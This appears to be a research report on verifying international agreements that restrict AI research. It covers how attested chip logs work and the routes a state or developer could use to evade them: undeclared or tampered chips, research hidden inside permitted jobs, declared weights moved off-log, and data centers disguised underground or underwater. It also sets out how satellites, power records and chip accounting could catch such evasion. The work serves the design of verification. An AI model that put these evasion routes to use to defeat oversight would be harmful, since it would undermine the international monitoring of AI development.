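# How a state or developer could bypass attested logging of AI research, and how it could be caught

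## What an attested research log covers and what it misses

An attested research log is a record of AI work signed by the chips that ran it. Several proposed international agreements would restrict AI research, including research done by AI systems, and signed records from chips are one possible way to check compliance. The parties to such an agreement are states, and each state binds the developers in its territory. The verifier is whoever checks the parties, either an international body or a rival state acting for itself. Restricted research is any AI research the agreement prohibits.

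### How a chip signs a record of its work

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The chip signs with a private key, a number that the manufacturer places inside the chip in circuitry designed never to release it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate vouching for a matching public key, and anyone with that public key can check that the signature came from the private one.

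When the chip starts, it loads its software in stages, and each stage computes a hash of the next before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character in the file changes. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs that number together with the hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of software it has approved. Because the random number is new each time, the party cannot pass off an old answer as a current one.

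A log builds on this. For every job, approved software on the chip would write an entry with the time, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and hashes of the code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Each entry would also contain the hash of the previous entry, so deleting or editing one later would break the chain from that point on. The verifier receives hashes and totals, so it doesn't need to hold the developer's secrets. If an entry looks odd, the verifier can ask for the code behind a hash, or have part of the job rerun on hardware that both sides trust and compare the results.

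In a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that some versions of the security features that attested logging relies on are already common in AI chips, because they help against ordinary hackers. A log that could withstand a hostile state would require solving further problems. One they list is how to establish which code a chip ran, and where the model and data sat, when the party being checked is trying to hide this, even if the verifier can trust the chip's system software. They expect that states could get around both checks built into chips and checks by devices attached to chips until research on these problems makes substantial progress.

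### Where the record stops

If the engineering worked, an attested log would give the verifier useful but narrow assurance. The verifier would know that a chip with a certain key ran approved software and recorded a certain job, and that nobody had altered the record since.

Hardware is declared when the party has reported it to the verifier and opened it to checks. An undeclared chip adds no entries to the log and leaves no gap in other chips' records. The same is true of unattested hardware, meaning chips that can run AI work but produce no signed record that the verifier accepts. Many older and general-purpose chips are unattested. Someone who extracts a declared chip's key or changes its circuitry could produce a false record with a valid signature. Even accurate entries contain only hashes and totals, which are not enough to establish a job's purpose. The log also misses research done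 away from the chips, such as what a researcher works out on a whiteboard.

Automating research could widen or narrow what a log covers. A person thinking through an idea uses no hardware until the experiment, but an AI system does its thinking through inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) on chips that could log it. More of the research process would then pass through machines that a verifier can watch. But Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Small models can also run on consumer hardware. Automation therefore helps the verifier only to the extent that the research runs on declared machines.

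### Two proposals that restrict research

The most detailed text to test a log against is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The ceiling is low by present standards: the draft puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen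 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at half that rate would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the outright ban at 10^24. A thousand chips would get there in a little over three weeks. The cluster limit therefore works fairly well against banned runs but hardly helps enforce the monitoring threshold, since the owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster could complete a run that required approval with no inspector present. Research can need even less hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett in which about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop.

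The draft restricts research as well as training because a cap on computing power alone would lose its effect as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If research continued at that pace, a verifier who began by watching for clusters of 16 chips would have to watch for clusters of about five after one year and about two after two years to keep the same assurance about what anyone could build. A single discovery can also save more than the yearly average, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, did with a 7.2-fold saving.

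A signed log is only one of the ways this draft would check compliance, and its proponents do not rely on it much yet. Inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on them. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation, in which a verifier checks a chip from a distance, is at an early stage. They think a party could probably circumvent even a mature version if the verifier did not know where the chips were. An owner could also decline to install the firmware. For the research ban in particular, they would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

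*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a useful second case because it limits research while computing capacity keeps growing. This combination requires more of a log. If a verifier can account for 99 percent of all chips, the number unaccounted for still grows with the total. Scher and colleagues argue, about their own scheme, that whether a violation is possible depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The volume of lawful work also grows with capacity, and the verifier has to pick out unlawful work from it.

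As of December 2026, neither proposal is in force, nor is any other agreement of this type. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

The United States and China are still at the stage of talks on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At a summit that week, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on another exchange. The White House expected that exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent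 then announced that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met on 19 November, and the known results are limited. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported before Washington had published its own account. A day later Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said on television that both leaders wanted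 humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. British prime minister Andy Burnham hopes to bring the G20 countries to a pact on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Research on verification is thus well ahead of the diplomacy. Its claims about what a verifier could catch concern systems that no two rival states have tried on each other.

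### Who would evade the log

Scher builds his analysis around three kinds of violator, and the log bears on each of them differently.

A state may run a covert project, an organised effort to do restricted research without the verifier's knowledge. Scher compares this to a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project has professional security and perhaps its own hidden data centers. It can stay off the log altogether, so the verifier has to find it.

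Established developers are in nearly the opposite position. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which is known for training models on scattered computers. The verifier knows who these developers are and where their declared chips are. They are very good at AI development and generally obey the law. An agreement would let them keep serving existing models, so they would have a lot of lawful work on logged hardware and staff capable of unlawful work.

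Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, whose motives may be ideological, can work below the size at which an agreement requires a log, so a log would capture little of what they do. Scher expects any progress they make to come slowly through the contributions of many people, or from a new approach to AI. Criminal penalties would reduce their number. His informal guess is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on whether people find the enforcement credible.

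Scher lists 28 candidate checks for a research ban. Only five concern the use of declared chips, which is what an attested log covers. Of the rest, eight are meant to uncover or discourage covert projects, twelve apply to declared organisations, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

### What the verifier has to get right

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verifier's job into three tasks, based on where the chips are. Preventing escape from the control regime means ensuring that chips already in monitored facilities are not used for violations. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that newly made chips go only into monitored facilities. Detecting hidden capacity means locating existing chips that the party kept back when it joined. An attested log mainly helps prevent escape.

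Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, detecting hidden capacity fails first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Controlling acquisition stays manageable for longer, since only a handful of firms make the advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them. Preventing escape does too, since the authorities can cut the power to a monitored facility if every other check leaves doubt. Yet existing proposals focus more on acquisition and escape, and two of the eight that the paper compares contain no measure for finding hidden capacity.

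Their confidence about escape applies only partly to a research ban. They base their argument on a threshold of computing power and consider only specialised AI chips, but restricted research may fit inside a job that stays within any size limit. Shutting down a facility is also a poor fallback under an agreement like Plan A, which is meant to keep the chips running.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem along similar lines. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the party described it truthfully and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all use of known data centers and rule out hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, from features on the chip to interviews and national intelligence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But their proposal covers the use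 of thousands of chips over several months, and much research needs far less.

Strength at one of these tasks does not make up for weakness at another, because a rational violator picks the route where it is least likely to be caught. For example, a verifier might have a 90 percent chance of catching fraud on logged chips and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster (invented numbers). A party that can use either route would choose the hidden cluster and face a 20 percent chance of being caught, even if the verifier raised the 90 percent to 99. Routes also differ in cost and in how much research they allow, and a violator may misjudge its chances, so it may not always pick the route that is hardest to detect. Still, a verifier cannot decide how much to trust a party's compliance from the strength of the log alone.

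A party that wants to do restricted research without a truthful record of it in the log could:

- use chips or data centers that it has not declared;
- tamper with attested hardware so that the signed record is false;
- hide the research inside jobs that the agreement permits;
- shift the work to people and small offline machines;
- shift the work abroad or to contractors;
- take declared model weights to machines outside the log;
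- rely on exemptions and definitions that leave the work unlogged.

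## How much computing power off-log research needs

Most of these routes take computing work off the log. What a verifier must look for depends on how much unlogged work the research needs, because sixteen H100s fit in two servers but a hundred thousand fill a very large data center.

### Three sizes of covert project

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but no job sustains that rate because chips wait for data and for one another. A reasonable working assumption is 40 percent of it. The verifier can judge bypass routes against three project sizes.

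| Project | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 18 days | 5 years |
| Medium | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Large | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The small project uses the largest cluster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $30 million for the medium project and $3 billion for the large one.

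### What past innovations used

The best evidence on how much computing power a researcher needs comes from Barnett (2025), who works at the institute behind the draft treaty. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations that went into DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, all concerning pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations used to train all of the researchers' models, and noted what hardware they had.

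The transformer shows how little computing power research can need. Its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Barnett estimates the total at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The small project could repeat all the experiments in under two hours.

Barnett's best-known result is that about half of the innovations needed less than eight H100s. His table supports this, but it gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen of those used less than eight H100s' worth and one used exactly eight, so "about half" is slightly cautious. Sixteen of the 23, or a little over two thirds, fit on 16 H100s. But the 13 innovations with no hardware figure tend to be ones that needed more compute, and ten of them took more than 10^22 FLOP. The true share that fits on 16 chips is therefore probably lower than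 two thirds.

Total operations are a firmer basis, because Barnett estimates them for all 36. Twenty-four took less than 10^22 FLOP, including nine that took a negligible amount, and none took more than 10^24. The estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the medium project about six weeks and the small one more than seven years.

All seven innovations that used more than 16 H100s are ways of spreading a model across many chips. A party with only 16 chips would have little use for them, so a limit on cluster size mostly blocks research that helps people with big clusters.

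These totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. They also leave out later papers that tested an idea at larger scale. Barnett started from innovations that had already proved successful, but researchers on a covert project would not know in advance which ideas would work, and would have to test the bad ones too. If failures took ten times as much computing power as the published work, the medium project would need about 16 months for both, instead of six weeks, which is still not long for a state program.

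Leading developers use a lot of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Barnett also found that, leaving aside innovations with negligible totals, the operations behind an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends held until 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to the medium project running for a month. (Training a frontier model in 2025 took 10 to 100 times as much computing, so the large project sits at the top of the range.) But Barnett's figures record what researchers used, which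 may be well above what they needed, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize. He expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones earlier and turn to ideas that need less computing.

### Discoveries that show up only at scale

Some improvements increase efficiency much more in a big training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

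The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs (the design that transformers replaced) at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with size, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at a 2023 training budget. They attribute another 3.7-fold gain to the "Chinchilla" scaling rule of 2022, under which developers increase a model's training data in step with its size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

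This helps a verifier, because a small project could not get most of such a gain and might not recognize the idea as good. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than their rivals in small tests but better in large ones. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly. He concludes that researchers who want to advance the frontier would need more chips and so be easier to detect.

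Barnett's figures for the same two discoveries suggest that a small project might well find a better design but would have trouble working out how to scale it up. The transformer came out of experiments that would now count as tiny, and its advantage was already large at that scale, about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets according to Gundlach and colleagues. The Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP to establish, which would take the small project six months and the medium one three days. An earlier team had got the rule wrong, partly because its models were too small.

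The extrapolation is fragile. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers could be sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with size, and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Scale also affects how quickly the verifier's job gets harder. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the draft treaty assumes, work that takes 16 chips now would need about two in two years. Cunningham and colleagues report the Gundlach group's rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold, the same work would need about seven chips after two years. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher best guess of 10-fold a year, including gains from better data and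 later stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, the work would need fewer than two chips after one year. These estimates vary too much for a verifier to plan safely around any one of them.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Whether a covert project with few chips can compensate with plenty of talented researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, talent and chips are substitutes, and researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of chips limits what the project can do no matter how many researchers it has.

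Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Their first model treats all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. Their second model counts only experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

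The data can't settle which model is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they say their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

The case that chips matter less than they seem to is set out at greatest length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts from a standard production formula:

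Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in algorithms, K is computing power, and L is cognitive labor, human or artificial. The weight α is one half. When ρ is below zero, the pace of progress has a ceiling no matter how much labor is added. If computing power stays at its present level (K = 1), the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace when ρ is −0.4, which is close to one estimate for American manufacturing, and 32 times when ρ is −0.2.

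Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and zero. One reason is that research needs experiments, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Forethought also points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's chips could support fewer experiments near frontier size, because training runs grew much faster than the chip supply. This is its answer to the objection that only experiments near frontier size count. It also argues that progress has several possible sources, such as better data or better software around the model, and a shortage of chips would have to block all of them.

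The debate is about large developers that add AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips, but the formula can also be applied to a covert project, because its ceiling on the pace of research is proportional to K. The baseline here is a developer that uses 100,000 H100s for research. With unlimited researchers, the medium project could reach at most about a third of that developer's present pace if ρ is −0.2, and about 6 percent if ρ is −0.4. The small project could reach at most half a percent and a tenth of a percent for the same two values of ρ. If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling.

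These percentages may be unreliable. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while here it varies by many thousands. Barnett's history also fits poorly with a ceiling as low as half a percent, although the small teams in his table benefited from a whole field trying out ideas alongside them.

Newer work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the Whitfill and Wu results inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing to future research, and Epoch AI's newsletter describes the evidence for them as shaky.

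Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test of whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. If it passed 15 percent, a hidden cluster would become more dangerous each year even if its owner added no chips.

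### When AI does the research

Until AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project needs scarce human experts as well as chips. Scher argues that after that point a project needs only computing power and the weights of a capable enough model. It could then skip recruitment, which would otherwise be one of its more visible activities.

Automating research also adds to the demand for chips, because AI researchers themselves run on them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research, so any estimate of a covert project's AI workforce depends on assumptions. The number of AI researchers a project could run equals its number of chips times the tokens (short pieces of text) each chip can produce per second, divided by the tokens each AI researcher uses per second.

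If a model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, and the chips run at 10 percent of their peak, each H100 produces about 500 tokens a second. The 10 percent figure reflects that generating text keeps chips less busy than training does. If an AI researcher generates 50 tokens a second around the clock, one chip can run ten of them. The small project could run about 160 AI researchers, the medium one 10,000 and the large one a million.

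These estimates are illustrative, and each could be off by a factor of ten. A larger model or longer working notes would lower them. The small project might run out of memory first, because sixteen H100s hold about 1,280 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 of them at one byte per parameter. Better algorithms would raise the estimates. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms.

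Those totals also leave no chips for experiments. If a project splits its chips evenly between running AI researchers and running experiments, the small one has 80 researchers sharing eight chips. At every project size, each researcher gets a tenth of an H100 for experiments. That is slightly more computing power than the transformer's inventors had in their one machine, and enough to repeat their experiments in about 12 days. An automated project would therefore run short of chips for experiments long before it ran short of researchers. A verifier who is uncertain about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power would also be uncertain about what the small project could achieve.

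## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

To run even the medium project off the log, a party needs a thousand H100-equivalents that the verifier does not know about and a building with enough power to run them. The verifier can look for the chips by comparing the number that manufacturers have made with the number that known owners hold. It can look for the building by its electricity use and heat, since a data center uses more power and gives off more heat than most buildings of its size.

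### The chip balance

In the paper search, the verifier starts with all the AI chips produced so far and subtracts those with known owners. The rest could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million had a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers elsewhere. They expect that a verifier could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

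These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. A verifier needs the number of physical chips to notice that some are missing, and their capacity to judge how much computing the missing ones could do.

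The ceiling of a million is uncertain because Epoch AI has to rely largely on company accounts. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for the ownership figures starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them. Google's own TPU chips come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range 14 times the size of the large project. Public data can show roughly how much computing is unaccounted for, but a hundred thousand missing chips would be well within the margin of error.

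China could also use the public figures to look for missing American chips, but the United States would learn little from them about missing Chinese ones. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Chinese customers held just over 5 percent, and Epoch AI groups them in one category without naming the companies.

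Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house part of the world's AI computing capacity. Estimates of that share range from 15 to 45 percent, but they come from different dates. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a 2025 edition of Epoch AI's data center database, report 15 percent of the 20.2 million. *Largest AI Data Center*, apparently an analysis of the same data, gives 26 percent for the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent in mid-September, across 86 sites. Its *Methodology* for the database gives 45 percent as of November 6, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent.

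A verifier trying to find everything should do better than 45 percent, because Epoch AI favors the largest sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024. But most of the owners Epoch AI tracks had little reason to hide their sites.

An agreement would let the verifier compare the manufacturers' customer records with the owners' declarations. Even then, some chips would have been sold but not yet installed in a working data center. Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, and its data center team assumes that they reach a working site about three months later. If the world's stock doubled in a year from 20 million, the chips sold in the first three months would number nearly 4 million, almost as many as the untraced remainder. A party could claim that hidden chips were still in a warehouse or on a truck, so inspectors would have to count the chips there too.

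### What a data center looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands around the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's researchers look for this equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

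The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers then found a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of Madison County and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Without news reports, permits or rumors, they might not have known where to look. They acknowledge that their database may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts (MW). The large project would draw 100 to 150 MW, just above that level.

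Once researchers have found a building, they can estimate its power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210 MW, which nearly matched a permit. A verifier could use this method at a declared site to check whether the cooling is too large for the declared chips. It would catch only big discrepancies, since Epoch AI expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80 percent of the time. At a site declared at 100 MW, an extra 10 MW for hidden chips would not stand out.

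Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the signs fade as a site gets smaller, allowing one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
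| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged air conditioners | Millions of ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs unusually heavy cooling for a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and can be cooled by a type of unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Even the medium project is therefore too small to look unusual from above.

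The limit depends on power, and the number of chips that a given amount of power supports varies. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, including servers and networking. At that rate, 10 MW supports fewer than 7,000. Newer chips need less power for the same work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a little over 10 GW for the world's stock in January 2026, or about two thirds of a kilowatt per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 10 MW supports about 15,000 H100 equivalents. As chips become more efficient, a satellite search that works only above 10 MW will miss clusters with more computing capacity.

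Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips and has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators put more power into each rack, but a covert project could still use it with less power in each rack.

### How well satellites and power records work

The main evidence for a detection limit at 10 MW is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed every one below. But the sample had only four sites below 10 MW, drawing 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, so the classifier wasn't tested on any between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier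 that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample included, or how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. The false alarm rate largely determines whether such a tool is practical. If it wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, a scan of a million buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads. They caution that their limit is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

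Electricity records offer an independent way to find data centers, which draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at some hours than at others. This narrows the search considerably for data centers of 10 MW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 of these worldwide, though it probably misses many in China. Inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and a load near 0.1 MW could also belong to any of millions of mid-size businesses.

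Power records are most useful alongside satellite images, because they can show that a building that looks like a warehouse has a steady 10 MW load, which no warehouse needs. But the verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get these records, and a state that runs a covert project may control the utility. The state could also generate power at the site to keep the load off the grid.

Other methods have similar weaknesses against a party trying to hide. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side in far more detail than a satellite can, but a state can close its airspace. Intercepting network traffic would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operators can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect cooling machinery only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion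 than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined party might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

### Underground, underwater and disguised sites

A state that wants more than a few thousand chips in one place could try to hide the whole facility. The best-studied way to do this, though one of the least practical, is to put it on the seabed. Teague and his coauthors examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s in sealed underwater capsules. Microsoft tested a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, now runs underwater data centers commercially. These are far smaller than a frontier cluster. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kilowatts, while the hypothetical cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

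Power and cooling would be manageable, because existing undersea cables carry much larger loads and seawater is an excellent coolant. Repairs would be the main difficulty, because a large training run needs people to reseat connectors, clean optical fibers and replace failed links. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, though not all would need a technician. A state could install many spare connections, but Teague and colleagues expect high costs and long delays even then.

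Satellites would probably not detect the heat from such a cluster once it was running. The rise in water temperature equals the cluster's heat output divided by the product of the water's flow rate and its heat capacity per unit volume. If a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide warms the top 10 meters of the sea, a current of 0.17 meters per second limits the rise to 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a lake or sheltered inlet, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.7°C to 2.4°C even for a slightly smaller cluster, so a covert builder would have to avoid calm water.

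The cluster's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Coastal states control the sea out to 22 kilometers, so a rival would usually have to place the sensor inside their waters. The rival would then have to distinguish the hum from that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which produce the same frequencies. To confirm that the source was a data center, the rival would probably need an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert host could detect.

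Construction is much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables this would need. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, so satellites could watch those yards too. A cable laid before the agreement took effect would escape this check, but ships would probably have to keep returning for maintenance.

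Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a much harder option than sites on land. A party could build in a mine with its own power supply and pass the work off as mining. An ordinary industrial building would be even simpler, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention there. Such sites may be easier to find than an underwater one once they are built, but they leave fewer signs during construction. This comparison is a judgment, because Teague and colleagues calculate detectability only for underwater sites.

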